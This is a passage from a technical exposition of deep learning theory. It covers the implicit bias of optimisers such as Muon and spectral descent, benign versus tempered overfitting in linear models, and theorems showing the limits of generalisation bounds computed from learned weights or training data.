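This data-dependent regulariser is informative because one can compute it from the training data without running Adam. However, Baek and colleagues have not proved that the procedure always converges, and their analysis assumes that the memory is very long and that the weights settle in some direction.

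Small batches do not have this effect on every optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent maximises the ℓ2 margin at any batch size. Signum, which averages the gradients over many steps and then takes the sign, comes arbitrarily close to the largest ℓ∞ margin at any batch size if it averages over enough steps.

### Muon and the spectral norm

The weights in a layer of a neural network usually form a matrix. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this structure, unlike the optimisers above. Any gradient matrix G has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values. Muon approximately replaces G with its polar factor, UVᵀ, in which all these singular values are 1. If G has singular values 100 and 1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first singular direction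 as along the second, while Muon moves about equally far along both.

Spectral gradient descent is an idealised form of Muon that uses the full batch, no momentum and the exact polar factor. It is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that on separable data with any number of classes, its margin in this norm approaches the largest possible value.

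This result does not determine which classifier spectral descent reaches, because many matrices can share the largest margin. Suppose the only training input is a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 in the upper left and zeros elsewhere, and its label is +1. A linear classifier on matrices predicts the sign of ⟨W, X⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Every diagonal matrix W with entries 1 and t has the largest possible margin if t is between −1 and 1, because the spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is 1 for all these matrices. A new input with 1 in the upper left, −3 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere has score 1 − 3t, so its predicted class depends on t. Spectral descent from zero reaches t = 0, but we have to follow the training to find this out.

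### A shared signal and one shortcut per example

Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, solved this problem for a particular kind of data and compared the result with gradient descent. Each input is a matrix

Xᵢ = yᵢS + λuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where yᵢ is the true label, +1 or −1. The signal S is the same for every example. The second term, called a shortcut, is a rank-one matrix peculiar to example i, with strength λ and random directions uᵢ and vᵢ of length 1 that are perpendicular to those of the signal. A fraction ρ of the training labels are flipped. The shortcuts are useless for predicting new labels, but the classifier needs them to fit the flipped ones.

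The comparison is between collapsed shortcuts, which all have the same v, and dispersed shortcuts, which each have their own random v. In an example from Braun and colleagues, one pixel in each image is altered. The shortcuts are collapsed if the altered pixel is always in the same column, and dispersed if it can be anywhere.

The main experiment used 100 training examples, a rank-one signal of size 1, shortcuts of strength λ = 125 in D = 100,000 dimensions, and a 45% chance of flipping each label. Both optimisers fitted all the training labels after one step and then continued for 300,000 steps. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent predicted new labels almost perfectly and gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent was much better.

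To see roughly why, suppose that exactly 45 of the 100 labels are flipped. In the first gradient, the signal has size (55 − 45)/100 = 0.1. The 100 shortcuts are nearly perpendicular and each has size 1.25, so their combined size is about 12.5. In both arrangements, gradient descent therefore gives the shortcuts about 125 times as much weight as the signal, and the max-margin solution it tends towards has almost the same ratio.

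Spectral descent depends on how many singular directions the shortcuts occupy, because the polar factor sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Collapsed shortcuts add up to a rank-one matrix, so together they get one singular value of 1, the same as the signal. Dispersed shortcuts occupy 100 singular directions, each with a singular value of 1.

The arrangement also affects the score of a new input, which is the sum of a signal part and a random part. The random part comes from chance overlap between the new shortcut and the learned ones. It is much larger when the shortcuts are collapsed, because the new shortcut then shares v with all of them. The values in the table come from substituting the experiment's settings into the leading terms for the limit of training and assuming that the random part is normally distributed.

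| Shortcuts | Optimiser | Size of shortcuts in W, relative to signal | Signal part of a new score, in standard deviations of the random part | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Gradient descent | 125 | 0.02 | 49% |
| Collapsed | Spectral descent | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Dispersed | Gradient descent | 125 | 6.4 | almost 0 |
| Dispersed | Spectral descent | about 3,200 | 0.25 | 40% |

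These estimates agree with the pattern in the experiment.

### The two limits of spectral descent

Braun and colleagues proved that in both arrangements, W divided by the sum of the step sizes converges to

aP + H,

where P is the polar factor of the signal S and H is built from the shortcuts. Let s be the sum of the singular values of S. With collapsed shortcuts, H has rank one and a singular value of 1, and a is approximately the smaller of 1 and

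(1 − 2ρ)/(2√(ρ(1 − ρ))) × λ/(s√n).

At the experiment's settings this expression is about 1.26, so a is 1. With dispersed shortcuts, H has n singular values of 1, and

a ≈ (1 − 2ρ)(1 + 4ρ(1 − ρ))/8 × λn/(sD),

which is only about 0.003. The random part of a new score is also of order 1/D, so D cancels out and the error falls exponentially with n. But the constant is small when so many labels are wrong. By the same rough calculation, reducing the error from 40% to 1% would take nearly 9,000 examples.

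The theorem for dispersed shortcuts probably does not cover the experiment. It requires (ln(n/δ))⁵ to be at most an unspecified constant times n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, (ln(n/δ))⁵ is about 16,000.

The reversal also depends on the strength of the shortcuts. For a signal of size 1, it occurs when λ² is much larger than n and much smaller than D. If dispersed shortcuts are much stronger than this, spectral descent generalises better with them too, in the range the theorem covers. If collapsed shortcuts are much stronger, both optimisers perform at chance. Simulations that varied how many dimensions the directions v could occupy showed a gradual transition between the two arrangements.

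### Why the overlap between shortcuts matters

If the dispersed shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, spectral descent loses the signal altogether. At every step, the polar factor moves W equally far along every shortcut, however much each example contributes to the gradient. It also moves W a full step along the signal, forwards if the correctly labelled examples contribute more to the gradient and backwards if the flipped ones do.

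The correctly labelled examples outnumber the flipped ones, so the signal grows at first. This raises the scores of the correctly labelled examples and lowers those of the flipped ones. With 55 correct labels and 45 flipped ones, the two groups balance when the signal's coefficient in W reaches ½ ln(55/45), or about 0.1. It then oscillates around this value while the coefficients of the shortcuts keep growing, to about 470 by the end of the experiment. In the limit only the shortcuts remain, and predictions on new inputs are no better than chance.

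Random shortcuts in 100,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but their typical overlaps of about 0.003 are enough to preserve some signal. The flipped examples are in the minority, so each must contribute more to a balanced gradient. When shortcuts overlap, the polar factor slightly favours those that contribute more, so the scores of the flipped examples would pull ahead if the signal did not keep growing. The effect depends on the squares of the overlaps, which are about 1/D, and adds up over n examples, so a is proportional to n/D.

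To prove convergence, Braun and colleagues tracked each example's share of the total loss. The shares change as they would under an algorithm that minimises the sum of the singular values of the weighted combination of training inputs. With random dispersed shortcuts, this minimisation problem has a unique solution, even though many matrices W share the largest margin. Once the shares converge, the direction of each step does too, and W converges to the same direction.

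### One step can be better than the limit

The first step of spectral descent from zero gives the signal a singular value of 1 in both arrangements. With dispersed shortcuts, the signal part of a new score is then about 80 times the standard deviation of the random part, compared with 0.25 times in the limit. Braun and colleagues proved that this first step also fits every training label, including flipped ones, if λ is more than 2s and D is at least a constant times n. Further training cannot reduce training mistakes, and it makes predictions on new inputs much worse.

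Collapsed shortcuts must be stronger for one step to fit the data, with λ above 2s√n, which is 20 in the experiment. Stopping early does not help at these settings, because a is still 1 in the limit. It also helps gradient descent little, since the ratio of shortcuts to signal is about 125 from the first step onwards. Where early stopping does help, the training error doesn't show when to stop, so held-out examples with reliable labels are needed.

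### From one matrix to large networks

These results show that whether gradient descent or spectral descent generalises better depends on the structure of the inputs. They do not show which is better for a large network, because the model has a single weight matrix and fixed inputs, whereas in a deep network the inputs to each layer change as the earlier layers learn. Muon also uses momentum, small batches and an approximate polar factor, and results for Adam suggest that batch size alone can change the implicit bias.

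All the experiments use synthetic data. To apply the result to a real network, one would need to know whether the features the network uses to memorise individual examples share singular directions, and how strong those features are compared with the signal. Braun and colleagues did not measure either. They list higher-rank shortcuts, practical versions of Muon and nonlinear models as extensions.

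The limits describe training that continues long after the model has fitted every label. Braun and colleagues note that most theoretical work attributes the advantages of spectral methods to faster or more even learning earlier in training. Muon could therefore be the better choice for a training run of ordinary length, even on data where its limit is worse.

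## When does the selected solution predict well on new data?

In linear regression, the input distribution can determine whether the minimum-norm solution is nearly optimal or useless. That solution's error on new data has two parts.

### Missed signal and absorbed noise

Suppose the labels are y = Xw* + ε, where w* is the true weight vector and the entries of ε are independent noise with variance σ². The minimum-norm solution is then

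ŵ = Pw* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where P projects onto the span of the training inputs. The first term keeps only the part of the true weights that lies in this span. The second reproduces the noise exactly on the training examples. On a new input x, the average squared error beyond the unavoidable σ² is

E[(x·(w* − Pw*))²] + σ² tr(C), where C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

Here Σ is the population covariance matrix of the inputs, and tr(C) is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. The first part of the error comes from signal the model misses, and the second comes from label noise it fits. Overfitting is benign when both parts are small even though the model fits every noisy label.

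### How weak directions make noise harmless

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions. Suppose the first k directions are strong and the rest are weak, and let S be the sum of the weak variances. If there are very many weak directions with similar variances, the weak parts of the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and each has squared length close to S. The Gram matrix is therefore approximately

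XₖXₖᵀ + S·I,

where Xₖ contains only the strong coordinates. With this matrix in the minimum-norm formula, the strong weights are the same as in ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty of S times the squared length of the weights. The weak directions thus act as a penalty that nobody wrote into the objective.

This penalty shrinks the signal in a strong direction with variance λ to nλ/(nλ + S) times its true size. The model learns almost none of the signal in the weak directions.

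The noise also divides between strong and weak directions. Fitting the k strong weights adds an error of about σ²k/n, as in ordinary regression with k weights. To fit the remaining error e on a training example, the model adds e/S times the weak part of that example's input to the weights. On the same input this gives back e. On a new input it gives only about e√(Σλⱼ²)/S, because the weak parts of two different inputs barely overlap. Over n examples, the squared contributions add up to about

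σ²n Σλⱼ²/S²,

where the sum runs over the weak directions. With a million equal weak directions and 1,000 examples, this is 0.001σ².

### Two effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues made this argument precise with two measures of how many directions remain after removing the k strongest:

rₖ = Σⱼ₍>k₎ λⱼ / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σⱼ₍>k₎ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ₍>k₎ λⱼ².

These are the effective dimensions d∞ and d₂ from linear classification, computed for the remaining directions only.

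Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant that depends only on how heavy the tails of the inputs are. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, the absorbed noise is, up to constant factors in both directions,

σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*).

If k* is larger or does not exist, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ², however many examples there are.

For the missed signal, Bartlett and colleagues proved an upper bound of order |w*|²λ₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, sharpened this to

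Σⱼ₍>k₎ λⱼ(wⱼ*)² + (S/n)² Σⱼ₍≤k₎ (wⱼ*)²/λⱼ.

Tsigler and Bartlett also proved a matching lower bound, averaged over random signs of the true weights. The first sum is the signal in the weak directions, which all becomes error. The second is the error from shrinkage in the strong directions. They found that a negative ridge penalty can sometimes improve predictions, because it cancels part of the penalty that the weak directions already impose.

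Reducing one part of the error can increase the other. If all million directions have the same variance, fitting 1,000 noisy labels does almost no harm, but the model learns only about 0.1% of the signal. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that when Rₖ is large relative to n for some small k, the interpolating solution is nearly as good as ridge regression with the best possible penalty, whether or not ridge regression can learn the target.

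### Three spectra

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish three outcomes as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess error tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. To tell them apart, they use an approximation from statistical physics. One first finds the κ for which

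Σⱼ Lⱼ = n, where Lⱼ = λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ).

Lⱼ is the fraction of the signal in direction j that the model learns. Fitting the noise raises the test error from σ² to

σ² × n/(n − ΣLⱼ²).

The table applies this formula to three spectra. In the first, ten directions have variance 1 and a million others have variance 0.00001. In the second, the jth variance is 1/j². In the third, each variance is one-third of the previous one.

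| Spectrum | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strong, a million weak | 0.09σ² | 0.011σ² | 0.011σ² | 0.11σ² |
| 1/j² | 0.99σ² | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| Each a third of the last | 109σ² | about 1,100σ² | about 11,000σ² | about 110,000σ² |

*Excess error due to noise*

In the first spectrum, the weak variances add up to 10, so with 1,000 examples the model keeps 1,000/1,010 of the signal in a strong direction, or 99%. The absorbed noise is close to k/n + n/Rₖ = 0.01 + 0.001. With 100,000 examples, there are only ten times as many weak directions as examples, and the absorbed noise begins to add noticeably to the error. For the error to keep falling, the number of weak directions must grow faster than n.

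In the second spectrum, rₖ is roughly k, so k* grows in proportion to n. More data only makes the model treat more directions as strong. With 1,000 examples, it learns more than half of the signal in about the first 637 directions and fits noise in all of them. Mallinar and colleagues showed that variances of j^(−α), with α above 1, give a test error of ασ² in the limit, so the harm from fitting noise depends on how fast the variances fall.

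In the third spectrum, rₖ is 1.5 for every k, so the noise can never be spread over a large set of similar weak directions. The model has to fit the last of the noise with directions of tiny variance, which requires enormous weights. Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound shows that neither the second nor the third spectrum is benign, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The physics formula does distinguish between them, though it is not rigorous and its values for the third spectrum are probably rough. In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments with pure-noise labels, three kernel methods showed the three patterns.

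Adding a little randomness to the inputs can greatly reduce the excess for the third spectrum. If we add a variance of 0.00001 in each of a million directions, the formula gives an excess of about 0.004σ² for 1,000 examples instead of 1,100σ². However, the model then loses most of the signal in directions with variance well below 0.01. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for spectra that fall exponentially, adding the same small variance to each direction makes overfitting benign exactly when there are many more than n directions and the total added variance is small relative to n, but not exponentially small.

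Few spectra are benign unless the dimension grows with the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues showed that among variances of the form j^(−α)(ln(j + 1))^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. Even then, k*/n and n/R_k* shrink only like 1/ln n, so halving the absorbed noise requires roughly squaring the number of examples.

### Why classification can succeed where regression fails

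Regression requires predictions close to the true values, while binary classification only requires the correct sign. Muthukumar and colleagues used this difference to find input distributions on which the minimum-norm solution fails at regression but succeeds at classification.

They suppose that a single strong feature determines the noiseless label. Survival is the learned weight on this feature divided by its true weight. Contamination is the standard deviation of everything that the other features add to a new prediction. For Gaussian inputs and labels with variance 1,

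regression error = (1 − survival)² + contamination²,

classification error = ½ − (1/π) arctan(survival/contamination).

Good regression requires survival near 1 and contamination near 0. Good classification requires only that survival be much larger than contamination.

Take 1,000 noiseless examples, ten strong directions with variance 1 and a million weak directions, and change only the weak variance. The approximations above give:

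| Weak variance | Survival | Contamination | Regression error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 49% |

In the middle case, the model shrinks a true value of 2 to about 0.2. This is a poor estimate, but its sign is usually right, because the million weak directions together add only about 0.03 of random error. When survival is small, the ratio of survival to the contamination from d weak directions is about

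(nλ/S) × √(d/n).

Regression requires the first factor to be large. Classification requires only the product to be large, so a very large number of weak directions can make up for heavy shrinkage.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the same three regimes exist as n grows. Their experiment used 529 examples and 12,167 features, 23 of them strong. The theoretical boundaries imply that, at this size, both tasks succeed when the strong features carry more than about 4.3% of the total variance, only classification succeeds between 0.9% and 4.3%, and both fail below 0.9%.

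These error formulas hold for a model trained on real-valued labels. Training on only the signs of those labels multiplies survival by about 0.8, and flipping a fraction ν of the signs multiplies it again by 1 − 2ν. If ν is below one half, neither change affects the limits. With enough effective dimensions, the results also hold for logistic loss, because the max-margin and minimum-norm solutions are then the same.

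*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) studied inputs with a few strong directions and a tail of high effective rank. Its results suggest that benign overfitting in classification also requires this structure.

### What the sample covariance hides

The effective ranks describe the population of inputs, and it may not be possible to estimate them from the training sample. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, point out that when overfitting is benign, all but a small fraction of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance are within a constant factor of one another. The sample eigenvalues are therefore very poor estimates of the population eigenvalues.

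The reason is the same one that makes overfitting benign. The weak parts of the inputs contribute approximately S·I to the Gram matrix, whatever the individual weak variances are. In the first spectrum, the sample covariance of 1,000 examples has ten eigenvalues near 1, 990 between about 0.0094 and 0.0106, and the rest equal to zero. But the true variance in each weak direction is 0.00001, about a thousand times smaller than those 990 eigenvalues. The sample would look almost the same with ten times as many weak directions, each with a tenth of the variance, although these would absorb only a tenth as much noise.

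Using the sample eigenvalues in place of the true ones therefore overestimates the excess error. The 990 similar eigenvalues have an effective rank of about 990, so n/Rₖ is about 1. This suggests an excess error of order σ², but the weak directions contribute only about 0.001σ².

Some sums, such as Σλⱼ², are easier to estimate than individual variances. If the training inputs are independent draws from the population, the average squared inner product between different inputs estimates Σλⱼ². This estimate requires access to the inputs. The learned weights alone do not contain enough information, which is why Bartlett and Long could prove that guarantees computed from the weights must sometimes be very loose.

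### Non-linear networks

The linear theory does not apply directly to neural networks. Very wide networks can behave like linear models in a transformed input space, but Bartlett and colleagues note that the transformed inputs violate their assumption of independent components.

In practice, networks that fit noisy labels usually seem to overfit in the tempered way. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet image classifier to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR10 with some labels flipped. When the network fitted every training label, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the dataset grew. On images of the digits 0 and 1, similar networks came close to benign behaviour if training stopped early. For the linear approximation of very wide ReLU networks, theory predicts an excess error of order σ²/d for d-dimensional inputs, so higher dimensions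 reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

*Deep lifts* (2026) reaches a compatible result for interpolating networks drawn at random. If a fraction ε of the training labels is corrupted by a bounded amount, its upper bound on the error levels off at order Wε, ignoring logarithms, where W is the network's width. This bound is consistent with the experiments, though an upper bound can't show that the error stays this high.

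Most proofs of benign overfitting in networks require many more input dimensions than examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes. Braun and colleagues cite recent extensions to networks trained by gradient descent and related work on attention models, the kind used in language models.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* removes the need for high dimension by changing how training starts. A small share of the neurons start with ordinary Gaussian weights. Each of the others is initially active only on a cap of the sphere on which the inputs lie, and the cap is so small that the neuron affects at most one training example.

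The Gram matrix of the linear approximation is then proportional to a smooth part plus a multiple of the identity, just as in linear regression with many weak directions. The ordinary neurons learn what ridge regression would learn, and the local neurons fit the remaining noise with narrow spikes. For 1,000 examples on a sphere in three dimensions, labels between −1 and 1, and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas give spikes that change a new prediction by at most about 0.002 (root mean square). Although the network fits the noise, its excess error tends to zero as n grows.

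There is a proof that a ReLU network trained by gradient flow can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. The proof requires uniformly distributed inputs, a network wide enough to stay close to its linear approximation, and a training time that grows roughly like n³. It does not show that ordinary training leads to benign overfitting.

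## What has been proved about predicting generalisation from the weights alone?

For minimum-norm linear regression, Bartlett and Long proved that any reasonable guarantee computed only from the learned weights, the number of examples and the confidence level must sometimes be far too pessimistic. Other theorems cover guarantees that can use more information, or restrict the method of proof instead, which is the main reason their conclusions differ.

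### What a guarantee may use

A generalisation bound is a formula for an upper limit on a model's error on new data. The bound is valid if, for every distribution that meets its stated assumptions, the error is within the limit with high probability over the choice of training set. It is tight if its value is close to the true error. The difficulty is finding a tight bound, since the constant 1 is already a valid bound on any error rate.

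The oldest bounds ignore the learned weights. Zhao derives the simplest one, for a class of H possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most

√(ln(H/δ)/(2n))

for every model in the class at once. For the CIFAR10 classifier described at the start, with about 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each, ln H is about 37 million, and with 50,000 training pictures the bound is about 19. VC bounds count the ways in which the models can label a sample, instead of counting the models, but they are also useless at this size. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, call bounds that cover the whole parameter space vacuous for heavily overparameterised networks.

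Newer bounds use more information. Each row of the table adds to the information a bound may use from the rows above, although a particular bound need not use all of it.

| Information allowed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The class of models and the number of examples | Finite-class and VC bounds |
| The learned weights | Norm bounds |
| The training set | Margin, sharpness and most PAC-Bayes bounds |
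| The training algorithm | Stability bounds |
| The input distribution | Bounds based on the covariance or its effective ranks |

Margin bounds usually divide a norm of the weights by the margin on the training examples, so they need the training set. Sharpness bounds also need it, because sharpness is a property of the training loss. PAC-Bayes bounds concern a network with random noise added to its weights. They depend on how much noise the training loss tolerates and on how far the weights are from a reference point fixed before training, often the initial weights. Stability bounds depend on how much the result of training changes when one training example changes.

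The term "data-dependent bound" does not capture these distinctions. In the comments on *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong and Alignment Forum, a reader asked whether properties of the learned model differ from properties of the data. The essay's author agreed that they generally do, and explained that the standard term covers bounds that depend on the learned model. A bound can therefore count as data-dependent even if it uses nothing from training except the weights.

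### Bartlett and Long's theorem

Bartlett and Long consider bounds on the excess squared error. A model-dependent bound is a function ε(w, n, δ) of the learned weights, the number of examples and the allowed probability of failure. They impose two conditions:

- The bound is valid for every distribution of inputs and labels at unit scale, which roughly means that the tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance one.
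- For the same weights, doubling the number of examples raises the bound by at most a constant factor c.

The second condition is mild. Any bound that never rises with more data satisfies it with c = 1.

For every such bound, there is a sequence of distributions, one for each sample size n, on which the minimum-norm solution has excess error of at most a constant times 1/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. Yet for most values of n, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2. The exceptions make up at most a fraction of order 1/log(1/δ) of the values of n between any two consecutive square numbers beyond a certain size.

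The distributions are ordinary examples of benign overfitting. The inputs are Gaussian, with one strong direction and about n² weak ones of equal variance, and the labels are a linear function plus noise. With n = 1,000 examples, there are about 920,000 weak directions, and the earlier estimate k/n + n/Rₖ gives an excess error of about 0.002σ².

### The same weights from two kinds of data

The proof compares this problem with one that has only finitely many inputs. The finite problem uses 2n inputs, drawn once from the Gaussian distribution and then kept fixed. Each training or test example consists of one of these inputs, chosen at random, and a label with fresh noise. The training set contains (2 ln 2)n examples, or about 1.39n. On average, half of the 2n inputs occur in the training set, and about 35% of the 2n occur exactly once.

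If an input occurs once in the training data, the minimum-norm solution reproduces its noisy label. A new example with the same input has independent noise, so the average squared error on such examples is 2σ², twice the unavoidable amount. About 35% of new examples have such an input, so the excess error is at least 0.35σ².

Inputs that occur more than once usually have conflicting labels, which no weight vector can fit. The least-squares solution instead fits the average label at each distinct input, so it is the same as the solution for a training set of about n distinct inputs with those average labels. The distinct inputs are ordinary Gaussian draws, so this averaged training set could have come from a continuous distribution with Gaussian inputs, where each label is the average of a random number of noisy labels.

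The theorem uses this continuous distribution. When the sample sizes are random in the right way, the learned weights have exactly the same distribution in both problems. But in the continuous problem a new input almost never resembles a training input, so the fitted noise does little harm.

In the finite problem, any valid model-dependent bound must be at least 0.35σ², except with probability δ. The weights look the same in the continuous problem, and the only other difference is that there are n examples instead of 1.39n. The condition on doubling limits the effect of this change to a factor of c, so the bound must typically be at least 0.35σ²/c in the continuous problem. If c = 1 and n = 1,000, that is more than 100 times the true excess error.

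The argument covers most sample sizes but not all, because the number of distinct inputs is random. That number typically varies by about √n, and the proof shows only that the bound is large for most values in this range.

The two problems are easy to tell apart from the training set. In the finite problem, many inputs occur repeatedly, and their conflicting labels leave a mean squared training error of about 0.28σ². In the continuous problem, no input repeats and the training error is zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to bounds that use the training inputs or the training error. It also depends on label noise, because fitting a noiseless label causes no error if the same input occurs again.

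### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, studied uniform convergence, a method of proving that, with high probability, training error and test error are close for every model in a class at once, including the one that training returns. One can use implicit bias to narrow the class, for example to models with small weights.

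They argued that even a very loose bound could help to explain generalisation if it changed in the same way as the test error. To test whether published bounds do this, they trained networks on MNIST until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10 (the output for the correct class minus the highest other output). They then computed bounds based on the norms of the weight matrices and their distance from the initial weights. The table gives the approximate effect of using ten times as much training data, calculated from the rates they report.

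| Network | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one example per step | Divided by 2.7 | Multiplied by 4.8 |
| Five layers, 32 examples per step | Divided by 2.8 | Divided by 1.7 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | Divided by 2.2 | Divided by 1.2 |

In the first case, the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the matrices' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth outweighed the factor of 1/√n in the bounds. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are also far too large, but they fall as n rises. With 16,384 examples, reducing the batch size also made the bounds about 100 times as large, even though test error fell slightly.

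The second row shows that the growth is not universal. The experiments are good evidence against using these bounds to explain why more data helps, but they do not show that every norm bound grows.

### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails however narrow the class is. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D. One training step from zero gives the weights

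w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The signal adds 2nu·2u = 4 to every example's score. On a training example, the example's own noise adds about 32 more, because w contains a copy of it. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier gets about 0.004% of new examples wrong.

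If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and leave the signal and the labels unchanged, the typical score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in this flipped dataset wrong. Yet the flipped dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a set of unlikely datasets with total probability δ, but it has to exclude the same set for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, the original and the flipped dataset both remain at least half the time. The bound must then cover a classifier whose test error is almost zero and whose error on one of the remaining datasets is 100%, so it must be close to 1. This happens even if the class contains only classifiers that training returns, all of them accurate, so complete knowledge of the implicit bias would not make this method of proof work.

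A similar effect occurred in a trained ReLU network. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had 100,000 hidden neurons. Its test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, because its boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small, harmless irregularities near the training data.

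### One-sided bounds and substitute models

The flipped dataset makes a good classifier look bad. Bartlett and Long point out that a guarantee of good predictions only needs to protect against the opposite error, in which a bad classifier looks good on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover truly one-sided bounds, but they show that it does affect PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state as one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

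Bartlett and Long's theorem closes part of this gap, since it covers one-sided bounds proved by any method. But it applies only to bounds that depend on nothing beyond the weights, the sample size and the confidence level.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned model and compares the errors of the two. In the linear example, a natural substitute keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. It has few parameters, so a standard bound works well for it, and the noise weights rarely change the prediction on a new example. This explains the low test error but requires knowing which weights are noise. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, object that the approach does not show whether the minimum-norm solution predicts well because its norm is low,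 or how badly other low-norm solutions could do.

### Access to the training set is not always enough

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that if the models are flexible enough, no generalisation bound can be tight for every algorithm and every distribution. This holds even for bounds that use the whole training set as well as the learned model.

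Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class contains a model for every way of labelling them. A fair coin decides each true label, and training uses 500 random examples, which cover about 39% of the inputs. One algorithm happens to return the true labelling, so its error is zero. Another returns a random labelling that fits the training data. It is wrong on about half of the remaining inputs, so its error is about 30%.

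Given the training set, the true labelling is itself a random one among those that fit. The learned model and the training set therefore have the same joint distribution whether the error is zero or 30%, so no function of them can distinguish the two cases. An estimate of 15% would be wrong by 15 percentage points in either case.

The general theorem uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. If the training set is at most half the VC dimension in size, any estimator is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more in roughly half of all cases, for at least one of the two kinds of algorithm.

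The theorem applies to any formula that uses only the model class, the training set and the learned model. Gastpar and colleagues argue that this includes many norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds for large networks, though they say that other readings are reasonable. The theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Its proof treats all labellings as equally plausible, whereas real labels are usually strongly related to the inputs, so the theorem is best read as a result about bounds that assume nothing about this relation.

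### When the algorithm is known

One of the two algorithms in the proof returns the right answer by luck. This objection would be weaker if a bound could also use a description of the algorithm. For example, if an algorithm returns the same model whatever the data, the training error is a good estimate of that model's test error.

Gastpar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which describes a trade-off. If an algorithm learns some family of target functions well, and the training data often cannot show whether the target belongs to that family, then no estimator can reliably determine the algorithm's error.

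In their example, an input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10. The true rule multiplies each number by a secret coefficient, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11. Any two different rules agree on exactly one in 11 inputs, so a learned rule has an error of either 0 or 10/11. The algorithm receives n examples, with n smaller than d, and returns a rule from a favoured family of 11ⁿ rules whenever one fits the examples.

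For random inputs, there is about a 90% chance that exactly one favoured rule fits the labels, whatever the labels are. A successful fit is therefore little evidence that the true rule is in the family. If the true rule is in the family, the error is probably 0, and otherwise it is 10/11. Gastpar and colleagues proved that no estimator, even one given a full description of the algorithm, can guarantee more than a 60% chance of coming within 5/11 of the true error, compared with 50% for guessing 0 or 10/11 by coin toss.

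This example is far from image recognition, but some networks can represent and learn similar rules. If the only digits are 0 and 1, the rules become parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. Suitable networks can provably learn some families of parity functions by stochastic gradient descent.

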